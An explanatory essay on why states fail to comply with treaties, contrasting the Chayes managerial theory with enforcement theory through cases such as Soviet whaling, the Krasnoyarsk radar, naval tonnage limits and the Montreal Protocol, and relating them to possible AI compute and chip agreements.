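# Ambiguity, incapacity and time lags as sources of treaty non-compliance, and their bearing on AI agreements

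## What does the managerial theory say about why states break treaties?

The managerial theory of treaty compliance, drawn from international law and political science, holds that most failures to comply are unintended. They happen because the treaty's wording was unclear, the government lacked the means to carry out its promise, or change at home took longer than the treaty allowed. The theory's best-known proponents are Abram Chayes, a Harvard law professor, and Antonia Handler Chayes, a former Under Secretary of the US Air Force. They favor clarifying obligations, helping states meet them and monitoring the results, with punishment saved for the rare flagrant case. The rival enforcement theory holds that states break demanding treaties when they gain by doing so. Treaty drafters have to take some position between the two, because it affects whether they put effort into advice and aid or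 into credible penalties. Proposals for international limits on artificial intelligence (AI) raise the same choice.

### Treaties, compliance and effectiveness

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law. It may be called a convention, protocol or pact, with no legal difference. An obligation is a specific thing the treaty requires of a party. Some obligations prohibit an action, such as testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and others require one, such as destroying missiles, cutting emissions by 30 percent or submitting a report every year. Article 26 of the Vienna Convention makes every treaty in force binding on its parties, who must perform it in good faith. Article 27 bars a party from using its domestic law to justify failing to perform.

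A state complies with a treaty when its behaviour matches what the treaty requires. Simmons (1998), in *Compliance with International Agreements*, a review of the field, distinguishes compliance from implementation (adopting domestic rules to give effect to the treaty) and from effectiveness (whether the treaty does anything about the problem it addresses). A country can pass the necessary law and never apply it, and states can comply well with a poorly designed pollution treaty without the air getting any cleaner. Kingsbury, in *The Concept of Compliance as a Function of Competing Conceptions*, objects that matching behaviour against rules presupposes a particular view of law, as a body of rules. The simple definition is enough for asking why breaches happen, as long as the rule is clear enough to compare behaviour against, but treaty rules are often too unclear for that.

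Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, use whaling to illustrate the gap between compliance and effectiveness. They write that the members of the International Whaling Commission complied fully with the catch quotas, and that the whale population crashed anyway because the quotas were too high. Ivashchenko and Clapham, in *Too Much Is Never Enough*, confirm that the quotas were too high, but the claim of full compliance was wrong. The Soviet Union, which had signed the whaling convention in 1946, was secretly ignoring the quotas. Its fleets killed an estimated 534,119 whales in all and left 178,726 of them out of their reports to the Commission. In the Antarctic they reported 2,710 humpbacks and took 48,721. The full story emerged only after the Cold War, so Chayes and Chayes could easily have missed it in an article published in early 1993.

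Neither unclear wording nor a lack of means explains the Soviet whale catches. Clapham and Ivashchenko, in *A Whale of a Deception*, describe a second, secret set of logs that held the true figures, and a fisheries minister who told protesting biologists that he would stop the whaling if they could say what would replace its products in the Five-Year Plan. The distinction between compliance and effectiveness still holds, even though whaling no longer illustrates it, since quotas set too high would not have protected the whales even if every fleet had kept to them. But the episode gives reason to doubt a clean record, because for more than two decades good compliance meant only that the paperwork was in order. Ivashchenko and Clapham (2015), in *What's the catch?*, point out that the Commission had no independent observers on the factory ships until 1972, and they find strong signs that Japanese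 fleets were also falsifying the lengths of their whales.

### A propensity to comply

The managerial theory starts from the claim that states tend to keep their treaties. Chayes and Chayes openly call this an assumption and say that nobody could verify it. Scholars often repeat the international lawyer Louis Henkin's line that almost all nations observe almost all of their obligations almost all of the time, but Chayes and Chayes know of no one who has backed it with data, and they doubt that anyone could. Iraq, for example, invaded Iran and Kuwait but not Turkey, Jordan or Saudi Arabia, and it is hard to see how a statistician should weigh the borders it respected against the ones it crossed. Simmons likewise points out that a rate of compliance needs a denominator, and that it is far from clear what that would be.

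The opposite claim, that states keep their word only while it suits them, is no stronger. It comes from realists, who explain state conduct by power and interest. Almost any act of compliance can be said to serve some interest once reputation and the goodwill of partners are counted, so the claim risks being true by definition. Chayes and Chayes conclude that the choice between the two assumptions should depend on which is more useful for the task. Their task is to improve compliance, and for that the realist assumption offers little except military and economic sanctions, which are expensive, hard to organise and doubtful in their effects. It also draws attention away from the institutions that do most of the daily work of securing compliance. Chayes and Chayes add that practitioners already assume that states mean to comply.

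They do offer reasons for thinking the assumption plausible, under the headings of efficiency, interests and norms. On efficiency, governments are short of analysts and time, and weighing the advantages and disadvantages again whenever a treaty rule applies would use up both. Following the rule takes less work unless something has plainly changed. Bureaucracies already run on standing procedures, and a treaty adds more. Officials who dislike the treaty will usually argue over what it means, because it is hard to persuade colleagues to violate it outright.

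Interests also favour compliance, since international law binds a state only by its own consent and a government need not join a treaty that harms it. Chayes and Chayes go further and claim that negotiation changes what governments take their interests to be. Before the 1985 convention on the ozone layer, the US position had to clear the Departments of Commerce and Energy, the Environmental Protection Agency, the space agency, the budget office and several other bodies before other countries had any say. A text that emerges from so much bargaining should more or less suit those it binds. From this they infer, rather boldly, that where breaches are endemic, the original bargain is probably at fault. They admit that power distorts the process. For example, the talks on the law of the sea ran for more than ten years, and then a new US administration found the result unacceptable.

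The third reason to expect states to comply is that they feel bound by norms. The basic norm is *pacta sunt servanda* (treaties are to be obeyed), and Chayes and Chayes think governments feel obliged to follow it much as citizens feel obliged to obey the law. Their best evidence, which they call circumstantial, is that foreign ministries draft treaties with care. That care would make little sense if the words constrained no one. But a state that expected its partners to obey only under threat would draft just as carefully, because the text determines what it may retaliate against.

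Chayes and Chayes accept that states sometimes violate treaties deliberately, above all when circumstances have changed since the bargain, and that some governments sign human rights treaties to please an audience, with little intention of carrying them out. But they think deliberate violation is infrequent. Their support for this is thin. They cite a general familiarity with foreign affairs and a survey in which the political scientist Robert Keohane went through two hundred years of US foreign relations and found forty theoretically interesting cases where an inconvenient commitment put compliance seriously in question. Cases from one country, chosen for their theoretical interest, cannot show how often states in general cheat. It is also a little awkward for Chayes and Chayes to hold that nobody can measure compliance while being fairly sure what most non-compliance consists of.

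### Ambiguity, incapacity and time lags

If most breaches are not deliberate, they must have other causes, and Chayes and Chayes name three that students of compliance had tended to overlook: ambiguity, incapacity and time lags.

Ambiguity is treaty wording that leaves a range of conduct neither clearly permitted nor clearly forbidden. Some of it is unavoidable, because drafters cannot foresee every case and technology changes. Some is deliberate, because negotiators who cannot agree can still conclude a treaty by choosing wording that each side can interpret its own way. More detail only partly solves the problem. The 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests was two or three pages long, while START, the later US–Soviet treaty on cutting strategic weapons, was the size of a telephone book. A long list of prohibitions lets states argue that anything not listed is allowed, and the text may become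 so intricate that only a few experts can follow or manipulate it.

A trade case shows how governments use this room for interpretation. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) forbade quotas on imports. Under pressure from American steelmakers, lawyers in the Nixon administration devised an arrangement by which Japanese producers "voluntarily" limited their own sales to the United States. Washington imposed no quota, though the producers may well have expected one if they refused. Competent lawyers could disagree about whether this broke the agreement, and international law usually provides no court that can settle the question unless both sides consent. A state acting in good faith may hold to its reading and try to persuade the others. A state may also use the ambiguity to test how much its partners will tolerate, as the Soviet Union was suspected of doing when it built radars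 under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

Incapacity is a state's lack of the laws, staff, money or technical means to carry out what it promised. It arises when a treaty requires a state to act, and rarely when a treaty bans something the state itself does, since even the poorest government can refrain from exploding nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. For example, the Soviet Union could presumably have dismantled the weapons that START required it to dismantle. After the country broke up, it was much less certain that all of its successor states had the knowledge and money to do so.

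The difficulty is greatest where a treaty binds states but aims to change private conduct. When a government promises to cut sulphur dioxide by 30 percent, most of the emissions it must reduce come from power stations and drivers. It needs a statute, then detailed regulations, then inspectors, scientific advice and a budget, and the promise can fail at any of these steps. Even wealthy states can fall short. Inspectors in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War found that its nuclear weapons programme had drawn on suppliers in the United States and West Germany, where controls on such exports were supposedly strongest. Developing countries usually lack more basic capacity, and many could not even compile the annual figures that the ozone treaty required.

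A time lag is the delay between accepting an obligation and making the domestic changes that fulfil it. Factories take time to re-equip after ratification, so a review during the transition will find breaches that a later review would not. Experienced drafters write the delay into the treaty. START spread its reductions over seven years, in phases of three, two and two years. Another method is to begin with very little and tighten later. The European convention on cross-border air pollution started in 1979 as a general promise to cooperate, and acquired limits on sulphur dioxide in 1985 and on nitrogen oxides in 1988. Chayes and Chayes treat human rights treaties as the extreme case, in which the lag may last for generations. The explanation is less convincing here, because a government that is slowly improving can look the same for decades as one that never meant to improve. Chayes and Chayes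 concede that some signatories never meant to.

### Causes and defences

Chayes and Chayes accept that ambiguity, incapacity and time lags could be called causes of non-compliance, but they prefer the legal term "defences". A defence is what an accused party puts forward once there is a case to answer, and it may excuse the conduct, justify it or make it less grave. For example, a state might admit that its reports are missing but say that it has nobody trained to compile them. If the other parties accept the defence, then strictly speaking no violation has occurred. States make these arguments in diplomatic notes and at meetings of the parties, and seldom before a judge, but Chayes and Chayes think the exchanges follow roughly the same pattern of charge and answer as in court.

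Treating ambiguity, incapacity and time lags as defences rather than causes changes what an inquiry has to establish. A government often has an incentive to offer a defence, so other states must decide whether to believe it. All three defences therefore depend on good faith. A state that reads a vague clause in its own favour may have a defence, but not if it knows what the clause means and is using the vagueness as an excuse. Article 27 of the Vienna Convention also bars a government from justifying its failure by citing its own domestic law. Chayes and Chayes come close to this position when they say that it is perhaps appropriate to hold a state to account for failing to take the formal legislative and administrative steps. Incapacity is a more persuasive defence once the law exists and the government cannot make it work.

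### How much compliance is enough

For a treaty as a whole, a single breach matters less than the general level of compliance. Chayes and Chayes compare treaties to speed limits. On American interstate highways, the average driver goes perhaps ten miles an hour over the limit, the police rarely stop anyone within that margin, and most communities seem content. The authorities are trying to keep speeding within bounds. Chayes and Chayes argue that treaties likewise need only an "acceptable" level of compliance, which varies with the subject, the period and how heavily the parties rely on one another's conduct.

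Missing reports usually count as a technical lapse, but a hint of a nuclear weapons programme does not. In the 1970s, US pressure ended plans in South Korea and Taiwan for reprocessing plants, which can extract plutonium for bombs. Tolerance can also end suddenly. Members of the convention on trade in endangered species put up with a good deal of slackness until elephant numbers in East Africa collapsed in the 1980s and they banned the ivory trade. Any party had the right to opt out of the ban, but the United States and several European countries pressed Japan not to, because a ban without one of the largest buyers would have achieved little. They were responding to a threat to the regime, even though opting out would have been legal.

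Chayes and Chayes conclude that the acceptable level of compliance is a political choice, made by much the same interests that fought over the treaty in the first place. This is realistic, though it gives a treaty drafter little guidance. An economist would increase enforcement until the cost of doing more matched the value of the extra compliance, but nobody can put figures on either. The comparison with speed limits is reassuring because one more fast driver seldom ruins the road for everyone, but Chayes and Chayes recognise that some treaties could collapse once defections pass a certain point, or after one flagrant breach by a major power. The acceptable level of non-compliance for such treaties may be very low.

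### Remedies

The managerial theory proposes a remedy for each cause of non-compliance. Better procedures for settling disputes address ambiguity, and technical and financial help addresses incapacity. Transparency, meaning that states can see what the others are doing, is supposed to bring national policy into line over time. Chayes and Chayes call the process that combines these remedies "jawboning". A state whose conduct looks suspect has to explain itself. The other parties examine the explanation, clarify the rule if it was unclear and offer assistance if the state lacked money. Once the state has no excuses left, it must either comply or defy the treaty openly, and even powerful governments find open defiance uncomfortable.

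Changing a treaty's rules can improve compliance more than persuasion can. From 1954 a treaty limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea with their ballast water. Compliance was poor for over two decades, and stricter limits achieved little, because no one could check what tankers discharged in mid-ocean. In 1978 the maritime organisation in charge required new tankers to have separate ballast tanks, which keep the water apart from the oil. The tanks were expensive, but any port official could see whether a ship had them, and compliance came close to 100 percent.

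Chayes and Chayes accept coercion but reserve it for cases that matter. They report that after years of fruitless exhortation, Japan joined a temporary halt to whaling when the United States threatened trade sanctions, and that the United States also hinted at sanctions over ivory. Some of the successes they cite owe a good deal to threats, and it is difficult to say how much persuasion would have achieved without them.

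### The enforcement theory's reply

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally good and punishment rare, but deny that good compliance shows punishment to be unnecessary. They argue that states mostly choose to sign treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. They define the depth of cooperation as the difference between what a treaty requires and what a state would have done without it. When that difference is small, a state gains almost nothing by cheating, so hardly any penalty is needed to prevent it. Deeper cuts in arms, tariffs or pollution make cheating more tempting, so the penalty has to grow to match. They derive this relationship from a formal model of tariff bargaining. They also doubt that ambiguity, incapacity and uncontrollable change explain the violations that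 do occur, many of which seem to them to be self-interested.

### What an AI obligation might regulate

No treaty limiting AI development is in force, so there are no breaches of one to examine. Evidence on how such obligations might fail has to come from domestic and EU law, draft agreements, diplomatic statements and measurements of AI progress. Such a treaty would resemble the sulphur dioxide case more than the nuclear test ban, because governments would make the promise while companies do most of the work it covers.

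The most tangible thing to regulate is the AI chip, a processor that carries out many simple calculations in parallel. Developers install them by the thousand in data centres. A treaty could require states to count the chips, restrict their sale or report where they are.

Another candidate is the amount of computation the chips perform. Developers train an AI model by running data through it and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs improve. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For example, 10,000 chips that each sustain 500 trillion operations a second for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) perform about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or ban applies. If a treaty set the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, this project would use about four times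 that amount.

The sum is less exact than it looks because people disagree about where one training run (the process of fitting a model to data) ends and the next begins. Developers often take a finished model and train it further, sometimes more than once. If each stage counts as a separate run, every stage may stay under a threshold that the project as a whole would exceed.

A rule could instead be based on what the finished system can do. A capability evaluation tests this, for instance by checking whether a model can break into a well-defended computer network, and a treaty might attach duties to any system that passes. Capabilities are closer to what worries governments about AI than a count of operations is. The drawback is that an evaluation can't be run until there is a system to test, while a developer can estimate a project's compute before it starts.

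## When does unclear treaty language cause a breach, and when does it hide one?

Unclear wording can lead two honest governments to disagree about whether a treaty allows the same conduct. It can also give an excuse to a government that knows it is breaking the treaty. Other states may be unable to tell which has happened, sometimes for years. Internal papers from a few Cold War disputes have since become available, so researchers can check what officials really thought.

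Disputes over wording fall roughly into good-faith disagreement, probing and concealment. In a good-faith disagreement, each side believes its own reading. In probing, a state deliberately goes to the edge of the wording, or slightly past it, to learn what its partners will accept. In concealment, officials know the conduct breaks the rule and lie about it. Internal documents are the best evidence of which one happened. Without them, it helps to ask whether the other side could see the relevant facts, and whether the state would have accepted the same conduct from its rival.

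### How the wording becomes unclear

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 illustrates most of the ways gaps arise. It limited the defences that the United States and the Soviet Union could build against each other's long-range missiles. The reasoning was that one side's defences would push the other to build more missiles.

Some gaps came from disagreements that the negotiators left unresolved. The treaty let each side test its defences at current test ranges and at any "additionally agreed" ones. The American delegation wanted a shared understanding that a new range would need the other side's prior consent. In May 1972, according to the record published by the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviet delegation answered that the phrase was clear enough and that both sides already knew what a test range was. The delegations recorded their views but left the wording unchanged.

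New technology opened a larger gap in the ABM Treaty, which described missile defence in terms of the equipment of 1972, namely interceptor missiles, their launchers and radars. In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) to develop new missile defences, some of them in space. *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (Podvig, 2000) sets out two views of whether the treaty allowed this. The traditional "narrow" reading banned developing and testing systems based on new physical principles unless the parties agreed otherwise. In 1985 the Reagan administration adopted a "broad" reading, which allowed development and testing until the parties agreed on limits.

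No court had the power to choose between these readings. The treaty had set up a Standing Consultative Commission, where officials of the two countries discussed complaints, but it could decide nothing unless both agreed. Most of the problems that the United States raised about Soviet conduct in the early years involved actions that the treaty neither clearly allowed nor clearly banned. The two governments dealt with several of these by drafting agreed statements, for example on what counted as testing "in ABM mode". In the dispute over the broad reading, however, the US Senate objected that a president could not reinterpret a treaty without its consent, and it prevailed. Podvig thinks that without the Senate, the Soviet Union would have struggled to hold the United States to the narrow reading.

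### General and detailed wording

Drafters can try to prevent such disputes by writing more detailed rules, but Chayes and Chayes also see a case for less detail. If the parties have some confidence in whoever will apply a rule, a broad statement of its purpose may achieve more than a long set of regulations. In the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949, the allies promise to maintain and develop their capacity to resist armed attack, but the treaty sets no figure for troops or money. They have argued about spending ever since, but the alliance has lasted.

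The United States had no such confidence in the Soviet Union, and its negotiators pressed for increasingly detailed agreements to leave less room for interpretation. That is partly why START, signed in 1991, was so much longer than the 1963 test ban, but the two treaties also covered different things. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere either happens or it doesn't, and other countries can detect it. START limited missiles, bombers and warheads, so its drafters had to define each of them, decide how many warheads to count against each missile and arrange inspections. Even the test ban, which prohibited underground tests that put radioactive debris outside the testing country's borders, didn't specify how much debris was too much.

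Detailed treaty rules also need upkeep. Chayes and Chayes compare long treaties to the US tax code, where precise rules create loopholes and have to be revised repeatedly. They add that officials working under complicated rules take shortcuts, which save time while relations are good but cause friction when relations worsen. Added detail probably helps most when it describes something the other side can observe. Otherwise, the parties argue about the facts instead of what the words mean.

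### The radars at Pechora and Krasnoyarsk

Article VI of the ABM Treaty, in the text published by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, allowed new early-warning radars only "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". An outward-facing radar at the edge of a country can warn of an attack, but it is exposed and of limited use for defending the interior. A large radar further inland could help direct interceptors. Such radars take years to build, and the negotiators wanted to stop either country from acquiring a network of them by calling them early-warning radars. However, they did not define how far the periphery extended.

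In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began building a new type of radar at Pechora, in the far north of Russia. Chayes and Chayes put the Pechora-type sites as far as 400 kilometres from the border, a distance that made it debatable whether they were on the periphery. They report speculation that Moscow was testing the limits of the clause, and that the lack of any American reaction encouraged it to build further inland. *New Phased-Array Radar at Pechora* (1976), a CIA memo sent to the Secretary of Defense and Henry Kissinger, among others, reports that the agency's analysts examined the site during construction and concluded that the treaty allowed it, because it was on the periphery and faced outward. If American intelligence thought the site was legal, its location alone is poor evidence that Moscow was testing the clause.

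The Krasnoyarsk radar was a different case. An American satellite found the large radar under construction near this Siberian city in July 1983, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. The site was some 700 kilometres from the nearest border, and the antenna faced north-east, across a vast stretch of Soviet territory. The Soviets might have argued that "periphery" could mean 700 kilometres from the border rather than 400, but they could hardly have argued that the antenna faced outward.

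The Soviet defence relied on an agreed statement attached to the treaty, which exempted large radars used for tracking objects in space. Moscow claimed that this was one of them. Outsiders found the claim hard to disprove, since such a radar can track both satellites and warheads. In March 1984 the Federation of American Scientists judged that the dispute came down to Soviet intent, and that few if any of the violations Washington alleged could be proved. American officials also disagreed about the radar's purpose. The New York Times, in *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (1986), reported that the Pentagon saw a possible first step towards a nationwide missile defence, while CIA officials thought the radar could give early warning of an attack. The treaty prohibited both uses at that site.

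The evidence that has emerged since points clearly to concealment. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, found that the Soviet government approved the radar in September 1979 as part of a plan for its early-warning network. By his account, the government hoped to avoid a conflict with the treaty by classifying it as a space-surveillance radar. Vitaly Katayev, an arms control specialist on the staff of the Communist Party's Central Committee, acknowledged in an internal note of December 1986, since published by the National Security Archive, that the radar contradicted Article VI because its antenna faced into the country. He added that the Americans were disputing the numerous explanations about space they had heard.

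Moscow nonetheless kept to its story. The National Security Archive's *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, a memo that Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze and other senior officials signed in November 1987, discussed what they might get in return for giving up the radar. In July 1988 a Soviet official still maintained that it was for tracking "space objects", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament in October 1989 that the radar was an "open violation", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. He added that the leadership had needed four years to sort the matter out. Hoffman (2010), in *The Glasnost tours*, finds his plea of ignorance dubious because he had signed the memo two years earlier.

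Hoffman cites an internal CIA report of June 1986, which concluded that the Soviet Union had chosen the site because it was near transport and would save money. If so, the breach happened because planners wanted a cheaper site, not because the treaty was ambiguous. The exception for space tracking gave the diplomats an excuse.

Talks did not resolve the matter quickly. In a statement of 31 August 1988, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (1988), the United States complained that it had been raising the radar issue in the Standing Consultative Commission and elsewhere for more than five years, and warned that it could conclude no new agreement on strategic or space weapons while the radar stood. In the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Shevardnadze tries to salvage something for the Soviet side by offering to turn the site into an international space centre,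 or to dismantle the radar if both countries promise not to leave the ABM Treaty for an agreed period. American pressure probably mattered a good deal, but so did Gorbachev's policy of openness. His government had already let members of Congress visit and photograph the site in September 1987.

The Soviet Union made a reasonable countercharge. In their memo, the officials complained that the United States had put a new large radar into service at Thule in Greenland and was building another at Fylingdales in England, neither of which is on the periphery of the United States. Washington replied that it was modernising existing radars and that the treaty restricted only those deployed "in the future". Both sides knew where the radars were and what they were for, so this looks like a good-faith disagreement about meaning, although it is hard to imagine Washington accepting the same argument for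 a Soviet radar in Cuba.

Years later the two countries swapped roles, and Russia complained about an American-built radar at Vardø in Norway, 60 kilometres from its border. American and Norwegian officials said the radar tracked debris in orbit. The Moscow Times article *Russia Says U.S. Radar Violates ABM Treaty* quoted Theodore Postol, an American radar expert at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who thought the Russians had the stronger case.

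### Secret rules for testing a "component"

The American tests for SDI are harder to classify. Congress insisted that they stay within the narrow reading, which banned the testing of "components" of a space-based defence, but it was not obvious when a laser or a sensor stopped being research equipment and became a component. Chayes and Chayes describe how the Defense Department set up a legal unit, nominally independent of the SDI organisation, to review each proposed test against intricate internal rules. The unit usually approved a test on the ground that the device, as tested, could not do a component's job, for instance because it had too little power.

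By their account the unit applied its rules conscientiously, which is evidence of good faith. But the rules were classified, and no Soviet lawyer had seen or approved them. The people testing a device knew the limits on its design, but nobody else could necessarily see them. Chayes and Chayes doubt that the United States would have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms. Even a programme this careful could have looked much like cheating from Moscow. Disclosing the rules would have given away some technical secrets, but it would have let the Soviet Union object to a particular rule instead of guessing what the Americans were doing.

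The Pentagon's treatment of a later system, THAAD, is harder to defend. THAAD was a defence against short- and medium-range missiles. The ABM Treaty restricted defences against strategic missiles but drew no exact line between the two kinds of defence. Podvig recounts that a 1993 Pentagon review found that testing THAAD would not comply with the treaty as then understood. The United States asked Russia to agree on a line, proposing that a system should count as non-strategic if nobody had tested it against a target moving faster than 5 kilometres a second. Russia also wanted to limit the interceptor's speed to 3 kilometres a second. When the talks produced no agreement, Washington declared in January 1995 that THAAD complied after all, and first tested it in April.

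I would call the new American reading of the treaty probing, or something close to it, because the text had not changed since the Pentagon's first assessment and the new reading came just when the Pentagon wanted to start testing. It was not concealment, because the United States adopted it openly. Podvig points out that the talks had weakened Russia's position. If Russia had not been negotiating over where the line lay, it could have formally complained that the Americans had crossed it. Instead, it could only accuse them of "ungentlemanly behavior". The protocols the two countries signed in 1997 still did not resolve the most difficult cases, which were faster interceptors and sensors in space.

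### Shelters over missile silos

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT I, an interim agreement that froze the number of launchers for their land-based intercontinental missiles. Each side monitored the other with satellites and other means of its own, and promised not to impede this monitoring with "deliberate concealment measures." The United States then put environmental shelters over missile silos to protect the work crews were doing on them, but the shelters also blocked the view from above. Whether they broke the rule depended on what "deliberate" meant. The Americans had put them up on purpose, but perhaps not to hide anything.

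Chayes and Chayes treat the shelters as the same kind of probing that people suspected the Soviet Union of doing with its radars, and they think both governments expected some of it. They don't cite any document showing that an American official chose the shelters to hide the work or to see how Moscow would respond. Probing is therefore a plausible description of the shelters, but there is less evidence for it than for the charge of concealment at Krasnoyarsk.

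SALT II, signed in 1979, banned shelters over silos if they impeded verification, whatever the reason for building them. This removed the need to establish a motive, since a satellite operator can tell whether something is blocking the view. SALT II never entered into force, but the drafting technique is a good one.

### Tons and fortifications

The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty on 6 February 1922 and agreed to limit their warships by weight, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty*. Even a limit in tons, which seems much firmer than a word like "periphery", depends on what counts toward the total. The same would be true of a compute threshold for AI.

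A ship's displacement, the weight of the water it pushes aside, changes with whatever is on board. The treaty therefore defined "standard displacement" as the weight of the ship fully manned and equipped for war, but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers. A navy could carry any amount of fuel without using up its allowance. The figure still depended on the amount of ammunition and stores the navy intended to carry in wartime, which other countries could not easily check.

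The drafters had anticipated some difficulties. The treaty, in the copy held by the National Library of New Zealand, defines a ton as 2,240 pounds and requires countries that use metric tons to convert their figures. But it also let completed ships keep their existing national ratings, so the same number could describe ships of different weights. NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* records that the London treaty of 1930 then gave submarines a separate definition, which excluded fresh water as well as fuel.

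The American aircraft carriers Lexington and Saratoga show how a navy could stretch the limit. The treaty restricted a carrier to 27,000 tons but allowed 33,000 for carriers converted from battleships or battle cruisers already under construction, according to the naval history site Naval Gazing (2018). Downs and colleagues report that the two ships were closer to 36,000 tons, about 9 percent over that allowance. The US Navy listed them at 33,000 and attributed the difference to another clause, which let countries add up to 3,000 tons to existing ships for protection against air and submarine attack.

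That reading was strained. The clause covered "retained" ships undergoing reconstruction, while Lexington and Saratoga were unfinished hulls, and the treaty set a separate ceiling for such conversions. But the Navy noted in its lists that the 33,000-ton figure left out the allowance, so an attentive foreign reader could have worked out the true weight. This makes the case closer to probing than to concealment, and suggests that Downs and colleagues are a little quick to count the carriers as plain violations.

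Downs and colleagues point out that the treaty did not define "naval base" or "fortification", which made it hard to decide how far Japan had broken its commitment not to fortify the Pacific islands it governed under a League of Nations mandate. Fuel tanks or a dredged harbour can serve merchant ships as well as warships, so a dispute about them could have been sincere. But the missing definitions would also have suited a government preparing for war.

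The same excuse was not available for Japan's cruisers, because the 3,000-ton allowance did not apply to cruisers. Downs and colleagues cite research by Emily Goldman, who found that the Japanese cruiser Atago exceeded its announced size by 20 percent, as did the Italian cruiser Gorizia. Warships often turn out heavier than their designers planned, so part of the excess may have been accidental, but that does not explain announcing the wrong weight once the ship was afloat. Goldman's most dramatic example, the battleship Yamato, was 95 percent heavier than Japan announced and carried 18-inch guns instead of 16-inch ones. But Japan laid it down in November 1937, after the treaty had expired at the end of 1936, so it is evidence of Japanese secrecy and should not count as a breach.

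The historian Robert Kaufman, whom Downs and colleagues also cite, concluded that Japan broke the rules systematically and often secretly, and that the United States missed most of the violations. More precise definitions would have helped with the islands, but for the cruisers, other countries needed a way to find out the ships' weight.

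## How did the Montreal Protocol allow for poor and slow states?

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, lists each substance by name and limits how much of it a country may produce and consume. These amounts are much easier to define than the weight of a cruiser, so ambiguity has seldom been a strong excuse for non-compliance. The parties worried more about governments short of money, trained staff or time. They gave poorer countries later deadlines, paid for much of the work from 1990 onwards, and set up a committee to question countries that fell behind.

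### What the parties promised

The ozone layer absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, rise into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which breaks ozone down. In 1987 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to freeze their use of five CFCs and halve it by the end of the 1990s. They also agreed to freeze their use of halons, which are chemicals found in fire extinguishers. The parties later agreed to phase out these substances completely and to control others.

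The limits cover production and "consumption", which the treaty defines as production plus imports minus exports. A government can count what a few chemical plants make and what passes through customs, but it could not measure the gas leaking from every refrigerator. Each party reports these figures every year to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's office in Nairobi, which weights each chemical by the damage it does to ozone.

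The protocol required parties to restrict trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed out. Victor thinks this threat helps explain why so many countries joined (*The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol’s Non-Compliance Procedure*, 1996). A non-party could avoid the restrictions by showing that it was keeping to the protocol's limits. By the end of 1995 the treaty's committee had examined data from 22 such states and accepted 13 of them.

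### Extra time for developing countries

In the preamble to the *Montreal Protocol*, the parties acknowledge that developing countries need special provision, and Article 5 gives those that qualify a ten-year grace period. A country qualifies if it counts as developing and consumes less than 0.3 kilograms of the original CFCs and halons per person each year. The treaty doesn't define "developing country", so the parties adopted a list in 1989. The consumption test excluded countries on the list that were already heavy users.

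The limits for the original five CFCs ended up as follows.

| | Industrial countries | Article 5 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1986 level | Average of 1995–97 |
| Freeze at baseline | July 1989 | July 1999 |
| Cuts from baseline | 75% by 1994 | 50% by 2005, 85% by 2007 |
| Phase-out | 1996 | 2010 |

The final phase-out dates are 14 years apart because the industrial countries later moved theirs from 2000 to 1996, while the developing countries kept 2010. The delay helped the developing countries because, by the time their first limit took effect, manufacturers in richer countries had developed substitutes and found out which ones worked.

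A grace period also changes a country's legal position. An Article 5 country that was still using CFCs in 2005, within its limit, wasn't in breach, so it didn't need to plead a time lag. But a baseline calculated from future use rewards a country for using more of the chemical in the meantime.

Baselines can also be too low. Many developing countries' baselines for hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), a later generation of refrigerants, rest partly on their consumption in 2020–2022, when the pandemic depressed trade. A low baseline means a low limit, and some countries exceeded theirs once business recovered. In 2025 the parties approved requests from 11 countries to revise their baselines, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Thirty-Seventh Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2025).

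### The Multilateral Fund

Extra time does little for a country that can't afford new equipment, so in 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund, through which industrial countries pay the "incremental costs" of compliance in Article 5 countries. These are the costs of giving up a controlled chemical, beyond what a firm or government would have spent anyway. If a refrigerator factory had to replace its foam-blowing machines and retrain its workers, and decided to double its capacity at the same time, the Fund would pay for the conversion but not the expansion. The Fund also pays for government ozone offices, customs training and data collection.

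The Fund began with $160 million for 1991–93, which rose to $240 million as China and India joined the treaty. By the early 2020s it had approved roughly $4 billion of work. The 1990 amendment that created it also states that developing countries' capacity to meet their obligations will depend on this help. If the help falls short, a country can notify the Secretariat that it cannot comply, and nobody may invoke the non-compliance procedure against it until the parties have considered the matter. The treaty therefore recognises incapacity as a defence in advance, at least when the donors are partly to blame.

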